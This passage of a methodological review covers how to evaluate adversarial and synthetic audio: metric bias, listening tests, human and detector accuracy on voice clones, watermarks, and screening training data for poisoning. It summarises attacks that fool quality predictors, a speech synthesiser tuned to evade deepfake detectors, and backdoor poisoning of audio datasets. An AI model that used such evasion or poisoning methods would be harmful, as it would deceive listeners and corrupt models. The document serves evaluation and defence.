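The encoder matters at least as much. In *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, Jeong (2026) applied the same damage to speech and environmental sounds and computed the distance with six encoders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the response to noise, lost bandwidth and echo was 0.46 with AudioMAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct audio, and 0.15 with Whisper. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech despite noise, so its embeddings mostly discard the noise. They were the most sensitive of the six to the pieces of a clip being out of order. VGGish, the encoder in the original version of the measure, was nine times as sensitive as Whisper to a one-semitone rise in pitch, which listeners would probably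 accept as normal variation.

An attack paper that used Whisper's encoder could thus report a small distance for audibly noisy clips. Jeong recommends always naming the encoder. Raw values from different encoders aren't comparable, since the same range of damage produced distances up to 149 with one encoder and barely 1 with another. Jeong ran no listening test, so the results show what each encoder responds to but not which is closest to human hearing.

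### Predicted ratings

A learned predictor is a neural network trained on past listening tests to estimate the rating a new clip would get, using only the clip itself. The best known, UTMOS, was trained on ratings of 187 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. In a 2022 competition, its ranking of systems had a correlation above 0.9 with listeners' ranking.

That figure is based on scores averaged over many clips per system, which smooths out mistakes on single clips. It also comes from the full competition entry, which combined several models. *SAMOS* (2024) notes that the version in wide use today is one component of that entry. Results may be worse on noisy speech, other languages or newer generators, because the predictor's training data contained little like them.

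Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, searched for changes to 30 clean clips that would damage the audio as much as possible while keeping UTMOS's predicted rating high. They succeeded with all three methods they tried, which were changing the waveform, the mel-spectrogram fed to a vocoder, and the latent space of a codec. In the waveform search, the first step buried the speech in white noise, and later steps adjusted the noise until the UTMOS score was high again.

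The evidence that these clips sounded bad is their PESQ scores and the researchers' own listening. The formal test, with 14 listeners, covered the opposite attack, which tries to lower the predicted rating without harming the sound. That attack was only partly successful, since listeners rated all the altered clips below the originals, but it exposed large errors in the predicted ratings. Listeners gave a mean rating of 3.11 to one group of clips altered in the codec's latent space and 2.01 to clips with plain random noise. The UTMOS scores for the two groups were 1.36 and 2.51, the reverse of the listeners' order. The PESQ scores were 3.21 and 1.32, which matches the listeners' order.

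Across the whole test, PESQ scores had a correlation of 0.90 with listeners' ratings for single clips and 0.96 for group averages. The clips from the first attack therefore probably did sound bad, although a direct test would have been better. Some attackers also search for adversarial speech in codec latents, so UTMOS scores for those attacks need particular caution.

Many papers report a model's predicted ratings as "MOS", short for mean opinion score, as though people had given them. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, ask writers to call these ratings "predicted MOS" and to justify both using a predictor and their choice of model.

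### How well the measures agree with listeners

Lanzendörfer and Grötschla checked 19 measures against a listening test of six codecs and vocoders. They used 11 clips of clean speech and 11 of speech with background sound. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| Measure | Clean speech | Speech with background |
|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ (learned, compares with the original) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
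| PESQ | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| STOI | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| ViSQOL, speech mode | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| ViSQOL, audio mode | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| DNSMOS (learned, no original) | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| NISQA (learned, no original) | 0.56 | 0.19 |

PESQ did very well for a measure more than twenty years old. The learned predictors that work without the original were nearly useless on clips with background sound. Only 11 listeners remained for the clean speech and 17 for the mixed clips, so small differences between measures mean little, but the gap between 0.90 and −0.07 is far too large to dismiss.

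Existing measures match listeners' judgments less closely for music. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, had 200 volunteers compare 18,000 pairs of original and altered music. The volunteers' similarity ratings correlated only weakly with existing measures, from 0.18 for the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.35 for a Fréchet distance computed with a music encoder. In a forced-choice task, the volunteers also picked which of two altered clips was closer to the original. Against those choices, the signal-to-noise ratio scored 0.26, the Fréchet distance 0.44, and a measure that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose 0.65.

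The clips in the study contained random noise, pitch shifts of up to five semitones, speed changes of up to 20% and compressed loudness. None of these changes came from an attack on a model, although the study is presented as a test for adversarial attacks. The trained measure had also learned from the same six kinds of change used in the test. Its result of 0.65 may not hold for a disturbance that an attacker has optimised.

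The difference between the two studies makes some sense, because the codecs all do broadly similar things to speech, so a measure mainly has to reflect how much damage there is. The music study included both noise and changes of pitch and speed, so a measure also had to put different kinds of damage on one scale, such as decibels of hiss and semitones of pitch change. Kilgour and colleagues saw the same pattern. For many distortions, different measures ranked the settings in the same order, but they gave conflicting results when one kind of distortion was compared with another. Their Fréchet distance correlated with listeners' judgments at 0.52 overall, compared with 0.39 for the best older measure.

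An automatic score is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one attack. It is much weaker evidence when comparing different kinds of attack, such as whether a regenerated clip sounds better than a recording with added noise.

### Why the attacker's own measure proves nothing

All these correlations come from audio that nobody had tuned to the measure. Tuning can break the correlation, as de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues showed with speech enhancement. They trained a model only to raise PESQ, and it raised the score from 1.97 for the noisy input to 3.82, which would have ranked among the best published results. But in a test with ten audio experts, the model came last, below the noisy recordings it was supposed to clean, probably because of high-pitched artefacts. The POLQA score also fell, from 3.11 to 1.46.

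A second model produced an odder solution, a loud click at the very start of each clip. The researchers then tested the click alone by replacing only the first sample of each noisy file with one very large value, which raised the average PESQ score to 3.46. The click causes an error in the step that matches the loudness of the two recordings, so PESQ greatly underestimates the noise. PESQ doesn't count the click itself because its analysis multiplies the first sample by zero.

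Few people train on PESQ alone, so the same group's 2026 study looked at models that use it as one part of a larger training objective. On familiar test data, one model's PESQ score rose from 2.91 when trained without a PESQ term to 3.56 with a moderate one and 3.73 with a strong one. Twelve audio experts compared these three versions in pairs without knowing which was which. A statistical model of their choices gave the versions strengths of 0.534, 0.371 and 0.095 in the same order, which means the version without PESQ would be preferred to the strong version $0.534/(0.534+0.095) = 85\%$ of the time. The moderate version did about as well as the one without PESQ on familiar data and worse on new recordings. For a second model, listeners also preferred the version trained without PESQ.

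A measure used to make the audio can't also be evidence of its quality, because the process favors any audio that scores well, including audio the measure scores too highly. This applies whether the measure was used in training, in adjusting each clip or in picking the best of many clips.

A quality score is weak evidence of how manipulated audio sounds if the attack optimized that score or fixed it in advance. GATAS uses PESQ to guide its search, so the evidence for its audio quality is its listener ratings, not its PESQ scores. Nafez and colleagues set their 27 dB limit in advance, so the figure describes the attack and isn't evidence that the result is hard to hear. The same problem can go unnoticed when an attack uses a ready-made generator, since some developers now train speech models to score well on predicted ratings.

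Adding more measures helps only if they are independent. Speech enhancement papers often report PESQ alongside three composite scores that depend heavily on it. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variation in the three composites.

### Choosing a listening test

People remain the final judges of how audio sounds, and a small, careful test is worth more than a page of automatic scores. There are five common formats. *Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning* (2021) gives definitions of most of them:

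| Format | What the listener does | Good for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion score | Rates one clip at a time, usually from 1 to 5 | Naturalness when there is no original |
| MUSHRA | Rates several versions of one sentence side by side, from 0 to 100, with the original available | Damage to an existing recording |
| Comparison mean opinion score | Rates how much better or worse one clip is than another, often from −3 to 3 | Small differences between two versions |
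| AB | Chooses the better of two clips | Small differences, with a simple task |
| ABX | Chooses which of two clips is closer to a third | Speaker similarity, or a match with the original |

A mean opinion score depends on which other clips are in the test, because listeners judge each clip partly by comparison. The same recording can score 4.2 among poor clips and 3.7 among good ones. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across papers. To show that a new attack sounds better than an old one, researchers have to put both in the same test. Cooper and colleagues also warn that "naturalness" is vague. Listeners may take it to mean clear sound, human-like delivery or a pleasant voice, so the exact wording of the question matters.

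MUSHRA deals with part of this by fixing the ends of the scale. The listener hears the labelled original, then rates a set of clips that includes an unlabelled copy of it and deliberately degraded versions called anchors. *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (2022) describes the two usual anchors, which are copies of the original with everything above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz removed. In the codec study, listeners rated the unlabelled original 98.7 on clean speech and the two anchors 18.7 and 40.3, so a score of 60 would place a clip between the better anchor and the original.

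Testers can also use the hidden original to identify careless listeners. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla removed everyone who rated it below 90 in at least two of 11 trials. Testers have to set such rules before the results come in, or they may remove listeners whose ratings contradict the hypothesis.

For synthetic speech the anchors are less dependable. *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018) leaves out the low anchor, on the grounds that it is extremely difficult to find one certain to sound worse than every system tested. A muffled recording of a real person may well score higher than a clear but robotic voice. A labelled original can also lead listeners to mark down a clip for its different intonation, even when both sound natural. MUSHRA is still worth considering, and *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) cites evidence that it distinguishes between systems better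 than mean opinion scores do. MUSHRA works best when the attack is meant to preserve an existing recording.

Direct comparisons reveal smaller differences than separate ratings do, as the results for DiffAttack showed. A claim that an attack causes no audible loss therefore needs support from a direct comparison.

### Running the test

The clips should come from successful attacks, drawn at random. Including failures would flatter an attack if they are the clips that it altered least, and choosing examples by ear would flatter it even more. Each sentence then needs several versions:

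- the original recording, where one exists
- the original after encoding and decoding, or a generated version with no adversarial aim
- the attack
- a rival attack, or random noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio
- an anchor that is clearly bad.

If the second version scores 3.9 and the attack scores 3.8, the generator accounts for nearly all the loss of quality.

All clips should have the same loudness, because volume affects how natural speech seems. Listeners should hear them in random order and not see the labels. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues used a sound-proofed booth, one type of headphone and a fixed volume. Each person heard 56 pairs, eight of which were for training or attention checks. Online tests reach more people, but researchers lose most of this control.

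The choice of listeners depends on the claim. A claim that nobody can hear a change should be tested on trained listeners with good headphones, since they are the most likely to hear one. If the claim is about ordinary users, the listeners should be ordinary users on the devices they normally use. All listeners should be fluent in the language. For speaker similarity, it also helps if some of them know the speaker, because a stranger's habits of speech are hard to judge.

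The number of listeners matters more than the number of clips. Suppose 30 people each rate 20 sentences in two versions, with and without the attack, giving 600 differences in rating. If these have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the textbook 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times 1.0/\sqrt{600} = 0.08$ points. This formula is for independent differences, and these aren't independent because some people are more sensitive to artefacts than others. If the average difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, that variation alone gives a margin of $1.96 \times 0.3/\sqrt{30} = 0.11$ points, and extra clips would not reduce it. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole listeners and whole sentences when calculating the interval.

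Forced-choice tests also need many comparisons. If listeners prefer the original in 59 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 69%, which includes an even split. For forced choices, Cooper and colleagues suggest a binomial test or a confidence interval like this one. For ratings, they suggest tests that use only the order of the scores, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same to a listener as the step from 4 to 5.

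Finding no significant difference between two systems doesn't show that they are equivalent. By that reasoning, a test with five listeners would make almost any two systems equivalent. To support a claim of equivalence, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, perhaps 0.2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The test with 30 listeners could show this if the measured loss were 0.05, but probably not if it were 0.15.

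A published listening test should include the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip, the exact question, the scale and its steps, and the statistical test. Cooper and colleagues treat these as the minimum. For attacks, it should also include how the tester chose the clips, which listeners they removed and why, and whether making the audio involved any quality measure. The most useful additions are the clips themselves, where they are safe to release, and the individual ratings. Readers can then listen for faults that an average rating doesn't reveal, such as hiss in the pauses.

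## Measuring whether listeners and detectors can tell

Quality ratings show how good a clip sounds, but a clip can sound good and still give itself away. Papers on attacks often describe their audio as "imperceptible" or "undetectable", and they may mean any of three claims:

| Claim | Suitable test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners hear no difference from the original | Play the original and the altered clip together and ask which is altered | People pick the altered clip more often than chance |
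| Listeners don't suspect a fake | Play single clips, genuine and altered, without the originals | People call altered clips fake more often than genuine ones |
| A deepfake detector doesn't flag the clip | Run a detector with a threshold fixed in advance | The detector flags altered clips more often than genuine ones |

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Listeners who have the original can hear that the voice-conversion trigger in *Fake the Real* changes the speaker, yet none of the ten listeners found a converted clip abnormal. A faint hiss is easy to hear next to a clean original, but it gives listeners no reason to think that a machine produced the speech. People and detectors also disagree. In tests with *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of manipulated videos, people judged the output of two face-swapping tools to be real half the time. For the same two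 tools, the best detectors scored a fake as more likely to be fake than a genuine video about 77% and 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

### Forced choice, sensitivity and bias

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a listener hears a genuine clip and an altered one and picks the altered one. Guessing gives 50%, and a tendency to call clips altered doesn't raise the score, because exactly one clip in each pair is altered. *OSynth* (2026) used this format to test whether people could tell machine-written meeting transcripts from real ones, and they were right in 213 of 378 cases, or 56.3%. If the answers were independent, guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% only 1.6% of the time, so the machine-written transcripts were hard to spot but not indistinguishable from real ones.

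When listeners hear one clip at a time, the share of fakes they catch depends partly on how suspicious they are. Someone who calls everything fake catches every fake. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the clips apart, from bias, the tendency to favour one answer. Let $H$ be the share of genuine clips that a listener calls genuine, and $F$ the share of fakes that the listener also calls genuine. The standard formulas, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues give them in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), are

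$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -0.5\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means the listener can't tell the clips apart. The value of $c$ is negative if the listener is biased towards answering "genuine" and positive if they are biased towards "fake".

The share of fakes a listener catches can mislead unless it is reported with the share of genuine recordings they accept. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. On Czech sentences, one examiner correctly identified all 16 genuine recordings but only 4 of 16 clones made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. The other identified all 16 clones but only 5 of the 16 genuine recordings. Their overall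 accuracy was similar, at 63% and 66%, as was their sensitivity, with $d'$ at about 1.3 and 1.4 after a standard correction for perfect scores. Their biases were opposite, at −1.3 (towards answering "genuine") and +1.2 (towards answering "fake"). Judged only by the share of clones caught, they would have scored 25% and 100%.

Percent-correct scores from different test formats aren't comparable either. An unbiased listener who classifies 60% of single clips correctly has a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.51. With the same sensitivity, that listener would score about 64% in a forced choice between two clips, because they can compare the two.

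### How many trials a null result needs

Suppose that listeners can really pick the altered clip 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing this in a two-sided test at the 5% level, an experiment needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

trials, where $p$ is the true share of correct answers. For $p = 0.6$, that is 194. It takes only 47 trials to detect a true rate of 70%, but about 780 for 55%. With 20 trials, listeners would have to be right at least 15 times for a significant result, and people with a true rate of 60% would fall short of that in about seven experiments out of eight. "We found no significant difference" after a test of that size says almost nothing about audibility.

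The formula applies to independent trials but, as with quality ratings, answers from one person aren't independent. In *VIPBench* (2026), a study of how people recognise voices, ten of the 1,290 listeners supplied 30% of the 124,876 judgments, or more than 37,000.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that show why a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that listeners can't tell clones from human voices. In October 2024, 50 people judged human voices and clones with a mean $d'$ of 0.10, which didn't differ significantly from zero, and the paper concludes that they had no sensitivity. Six days later, another 50 people judged the same clips mixed with a third kind of voice, and their $d'$ of 0.13 did differ significantly from zero. The two values are practically the same, and both are tiny. A claim that people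 can't hear a difference needs the same kind of equivalence test as a claim about quality ratings, with the limit set in terms of $d'$.

### Experiments on cloned voices

Most experiments play listeners one clip at a time and ask whether it is real or generated. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) was preregistered and used clips from Lavan and colleagues. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used the most cloned speakers, 220. The last row of the table gives an older experiment by Mai and colleagues for comparison, as summarised in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). An asterisk marks a rough $d'$ calculated from published percentages or counts.

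| Experiment | Listeners | Source of the fakes | Correct | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinka and colleagues, November 2026, Czech | 2 forensic examiners | ElevenLabs, 2024 | 64%* | 1.3 and 1.4* |
| Ivory and colleagues, June 2026 | 172 | ElevenLabs, 2024 | 54% | 0.20 |
| Yang and colleagues, March 2026, before training | 30 | GPT-SoVITS, fine-tuned | – | 0.27 |
| Bhatti and colleagues, February 2026 | 22 | Play.ht, generic voices | 37.5% | −0.64* |
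| Lavan and colleagues, September 2025 | 50, then 50 others | ElevenLabs, 2024 | 52%, 51%* | 0.10, 0.13 |
| Barrington and colleagues, March 2025 | 300 | ElevenLabs | 64%* | 0.7* |
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 529 | Older systems | 73% | 1.2* |

Three groups of listeners have judged the clones made by Lavan and colleagues, and their sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.20. Ivory and colleagues had enough answers (6,880) to show that 54% accuracy was better than chance, but a person who is right that often is of little use as a safeguard. The listeners' confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

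Lavan and colleagues made the clones harder to detect by regenerating any with an obvious fault and removing breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. Ivory and colleagues report that people who relied on breathing did slightly better, but the clips came from a set without breaths, so this may well be a chance finding among the eight cues they tested. Barrington and colleagues used less polished recordings, some of them unscripted, and their listeners did better, particularly on longer and unscripted clips. An attacker can also discard bad takes, so the lower accuracy figures are probably the better guide to a short, carefully chosen clip. All these clones are at least two years old, and people may well do worse with newer ones.

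For scam calls, Bhatti and colleagues report a $d'$ near zero, but 37.5% correct on equal numbers of real and generated clips implies −0.64 or lower. A value that far below zero means that people heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The study had only two generated voices and two human readers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

Training has so far had little measurable effect on how well listeners tell human speech from generated speech. Yang and colleagues played listeners 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Sensitivity to human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but the overall change across human speech and two kinds of clone fell just short of significance ($p = 0.057$). Thirty listeners are too few to rule out a useful gain, although the paper's title says that training doesn't improve discrimination. The change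 in bias was much clearer. After training on recordings of which two thirds were generated, listeners called fewer clips human.

Bias also depends on the other clips in the test. Listeners called the same human recordings human 81% of the time when Lavan and colleagues mixed them with generic AI voices, and 62% when they mixed them with clones. All the listeners in the table also knew that some clips were fake. People usually have no such warning when they answer the phone, so they probably notice a smaller share of fakes in ordinary life.

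### Recognising the person is a separate question

Barrington and colleagues gave another 304 people pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people said "same" about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median rate of "same" answers was 11%. In the separate real-or-AI test, listeners recognised 61% of the clones as generated. A clone can sound like its target and still sound artificial, so likeness and detectability have to be measured separately.

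Forensic casework has the same gap. An examiner's likelihood ratio compares how well a recording fits the known speaker with how well it fits somebody else, and a ratio above 1 favours the known speaker. It doesn't test whether a human produced the speech. One examiner in the Czech study, who had been told to consider synthesis, also ran 20 recordings through the usual comparison software. The four genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four complete ElevenLabs clones scored 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner didn't flag either, though one had an average pitch of 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in the speaker's reference recording. Four speakers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a high speaker-similarity score is no evidence that a recording is genuine.

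### Recordings with a generated part

Malinka and colleagues also made recordings in which one sentence of four was synthetic. In English, the examiners caught 7 of 18 such ElevenLabs sentences (39%), compared with 65% when all four sentences were synthetic. In Czech, they caught 63% in both cases, though only eight of the judgments of partly synthetic recordings were in Czech. The likelihood ratio hardly helped, because it covered the whole recording, three quarters of which was real. All four partly cloned ElevenLabs recordings scored within the range of the genuine ones, and the examiner flagged only one.

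*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of listeners' accuracy. The lowest accuracy is 16%, for partly fake speech. Many of the other studies report accuracies between 60% and 80%.

Asking people to mark the suspicious parts of a clip gives more detail but makes the scores harder to interpret. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark suspicious moments in genuine, fully synthetic and partly synthetic speech. The paper reports that people detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but the score is the share of 0.2-second windows that a listener marked correctly. Someone who was sure that a ten-second clip was fake but flagged only the worst moment would score around 5%. The same people rated synthetic and genuine speech differently for quality, so they evidently heard something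 that their marks didn't capture.

### How deepfake detectors work

A detector first extracts features from the audio, then uses a classifier to turn them into a score for how likely the clip is to be fake. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes two main kinds of feature. Some are compact descriptions of the sound spectrum that speech researchers designed by hand years ago. Others come from large models that learned the patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. The best entries in recent competitions combined several features and classifiers.

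Today's detectors mainly pick up small irregularities in the waveform, many of which people can't hear, so a detector can catch a clip that fools every listener. The detectors' main weakness is that a new generator leaves different irregularities, which a detector trained on known generators may miss. King considers this the hardest problem in the field. One response is to learn a tight description of genuine speech and treat anything that doesn't fit it as suspect. But genuine speech also varies a great deal, and King expects every detector to flag some of it.

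### Equal error rate and area under the curve

Turning a detector's score into a decision requires a threshold. Suppose five genuine clips score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five fakes score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one fake (0.35) and flags one genuine clip (0.7). Both error rates are 20%, so that is the equal error rate. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but doubles the miss rate to 40%.

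The area under the curve does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip. In the example, the fake scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Both measures show how well the scores separate the two groups, but not how a detector performs at the threshold its owner uses. *SENTRY* (2026), a detector for small devices, reaches an equal error rate of 1.25% on one set of familiar generators and 5.05% on another. Its accuracy figure for each generator uses the threshold that suits that generator best. A detector's owner couldn't choose the threshold that way, because they wouldn't know which generator made a clip.

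With a fixed threshold, a detector's false alarm rate can rise on recordings from a new source. The detector in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), an entry to the 2026 ImageCLEF competition, flagged none of the real recordings in the organisers' public set but 11.25% of those from an unseen source. The entry also applied a rule based on each file's sampling rate, which may account for some of those errors.

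### What the benchmarks show

The best-known tests are the ASVspoof challenges. Developers often train on the 2019 data and test on the 2021 data. The 2021 set contains 181,566 clips from 13 unfamiliar generation methods, sent through seven codec and transmission conditions, according to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026). Many papers also use In-the-Wild, which has 31,779 clips, including deepfakes gathered from public sources. The newer ASVspoof 5 uses crowdsourced recordings and includes adversarial attacks. Good results on any of these sets call for some caution, because King notes that detectors in earlier rounds exploited flaws such as stretches of digital silence, which fakes outside the tests need not contain.

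Ordinary compression has little effect on detectors whose developers planned for it. *BreathNet* (2026) compares three recent detectors on the 2021 data. Their equal error rates were 1.7% to 2.0% without compression and 1.5% to 2.1% under four kinds of MP3 and M4A compression. The type of generator made a larger difference. Error rates were 2.7% to 4.3% on fakes from neural systems that generate speech piece by piece, and below 1% on fakes from other neural systems. Other detectors are less robust. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), which draws on Speech-DF-Arena, a 2025 comparison of 25 systems, suggests that some rely on faint high-frequency traces that noise or compression destroys.

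Neural codecs, which compress calls, can leave a speech generator's traces in a real voice because they use the same kind of decoder as many generators. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) provides a test set of real and fake speech passed through seven of these codecs. A tester whose users make internet calls should include genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec.

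*Echoes* (2026) isolates the effect of an unfamiliar music generator by leaving each of twelve generators out of training in turn. The mean equal error rate on the omitted generator was 22.33%, about 7 percentage points higher than when the detector had trained on it. The increase was only 2 or 3 points for some generators and 10 or 11 for others. Error rates also varied substantially between unfamiliar generators of environmental sound in *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), although with a small sample of black-box fakes to train on, the best system in one track had equal error rates of only 0.35% and 0.15% on two generators. An average over many generators can therefore hide a high error rate on the one an attacker would choose.

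Cui, Salvi and colleagues report in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) that tuning a speech synthesiser to evade detectors raised the equal error rate from 0.85% to about 23% for a detector that was not used in the tuning.

Partial edits force a trade-off between missed edits and false alarms. If a detector averages its score over a ten-second clip, half a second of generated speech contributes only 5% of the average. If it instead scores each of the 20 half-second pieces and flags the clip when any piece looks fake, false alarms add up. With a false alarm rate of 1% per piece and independent errors, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ of genuine clips. A good equal error rate on complete fakes doesn't show how well a detector finds partial edits, so Malinka and colleagues recommend testing on segments as well as on whole recordings.

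### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector with 5% errors in both directions checks a million clips, of which 1% are generated:

| | Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Genuine | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, or 16%, are correct. With the 11.25% false alarm rate from the ImageCLEF entry, only 8% would be correct even if the detector caught every fake. Anyone who used such a detector to filter a dataset would discard mostly genuine clips.

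Asking people to check the flagged clips would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to 26%, and would lose 39% of the fakes the detector had found. This estimate assumes that people perform as they did in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which case they would confirm 5,776 of the fakes and wrongly confirm about 16,100 genuine clips. Even this gain depends on people and detectors making unrelated mistakes, and King cites a study in which both struggled with some of the same kinds of fake.

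A stricter threshold usually makes a larger share of flags correct. With 10,000 fakes and 990,000 genuine clips, if the detector flagged only 0.1% of the genuine clips and still caught 70% of the fakes, 7,000 of its 7,990 flags would be right, or 88%. The equal error rate doesn't show whether a detector can do this, so testers should ask for the share of fakes caught at a false alarm rate that suits the intended use, with that rate measured on genuine recordings like their own. For court evidence, Malinka and colleagues recommend leaving the question of origin open if a laboratory can't validate the detector under the conditions of the case.

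### Watermarks and provenance records

The maker of a generator can avoid some of this guesswork by watermarking its output. A watermark may show only that the audio was generated, or it may also identify the model or user. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes speech watermarks that also show which sections carry the mark, which helps when somebody inserts generated words into a real recording.

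A provenance record is stored separately from the audio signal. Under the C2PA standard, for example, software attaches a signed statement of where a file came from and how it has been edited. The signature reveals later tampering with the file. But the record is lost if someone plays the audio through a loudspeaker and records it again, and a platform may strip the record when it converts an upload. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) notes that such standards depend on widespread adoption.

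Both methods work only for generators whose makers cooperate. In the example above, suppose half of the 10,000 generated clips come from generators that add a watermark, and 90% of those marks are still readable. A watermark reader finds 4,500 of the generated clips. If it also wrongly finds a mark in one genuine clip per 100,000, it adds about ten false alarms, so more than 99% of the clips it flags are generated. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a clip is genuine. Of the 995,500 clips without a readable mark, 5,500 are generated, so a missing mark lowers the chance that a clip is generated only from 1% to 0.55%.

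The 90% figure is an assumption, and a tester should replace it with a measurement. *Bloodroot* gives a reason to doubt it, because its watermark worked much less well as a backdoor trigger after filtering, although the watermark's own detector might have recognized it better than the poisoned model did. A direct test would run marked and unmarked clips through the compression, resampling and phone lines used in practice, then count misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold.

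Labels can also change how people listen. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, a label that affirmed a trusted source had no clear effect on accuracy, but people who saw it spent 32 seconds less on each clip. A false label might therefore discourage careful checking.

### The EU duty to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form, and requires anyone who publishes deepfakes to disclose them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date. In May 2026, Erscoi and Kinnunen wrote that the duty was due to take effect that year, while the code of practice on marking content was still in draft. Amendments have since moved some of the Act's deadlines, so the date that applies to a particular generator is worth checking.

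The law requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, but sets no minimum share of marks that must survive compression or a phone call. It also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. Some lawfully edited speech will therefore be unmarked, as will the output of anyone who ignores the law.

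## Screening training data and cleaning suspect audio

Much generated audio carries no readable mark, and detectors make mistakes, so a developer can't count on keeping generated audio out of a training set. Many good datasets also include synthetic speech on purpose. The developer therefore needs several defences, in this order: record where the audio came from, screen it, train a comparison model on trusted data, test the finished model, and limit what a spoken command can do on its own. Kamel and colleagues note that research on audio poisoning lacks standard benchmarks and threat models, so some of these steps are justified more by how the attacks work than by measured results.

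### Record where the audio came from

For each clip, the developer should store the source, the account that supplied it, the date, who or what wrote the label, and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. Many datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the recording at an address can change after someone checks it but before someone downloads it. Comparing the hash of the checked file with the hash of the downloaded file reveals the change.

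These records also let the developer limit how many clips each account can supply. As calculated earlier, an outsider needs 202 clips to poison 1% of a dataset that starts with 20,000. With a limit of 50 clips per account, the attacker needs five accounts. When one poisoned clip turns up, the developer can remove that account's other clips too. Records offer little protection against an insider, or against an honest contributor who has unknowingly collected poisoned files.

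### How much public audio is generated

The most detailed public figures come from Deezer, a music streaming service that runs its own detector on the music it receives. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), fully generated tracks first made up more than half of a day's new music in June 2026, and nearly 90,000 now arrive each day. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. The detector works best on generators for which Deezer has examples, so it could miss more tracks from a new generator.

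*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives a total of more than 42 million generated tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. This doesn't quite fit with Deezer's count of 13.4 million for 2025, which leaves at least 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day. The later total may include older tracks that Deezer found by rescanning its catalogue.

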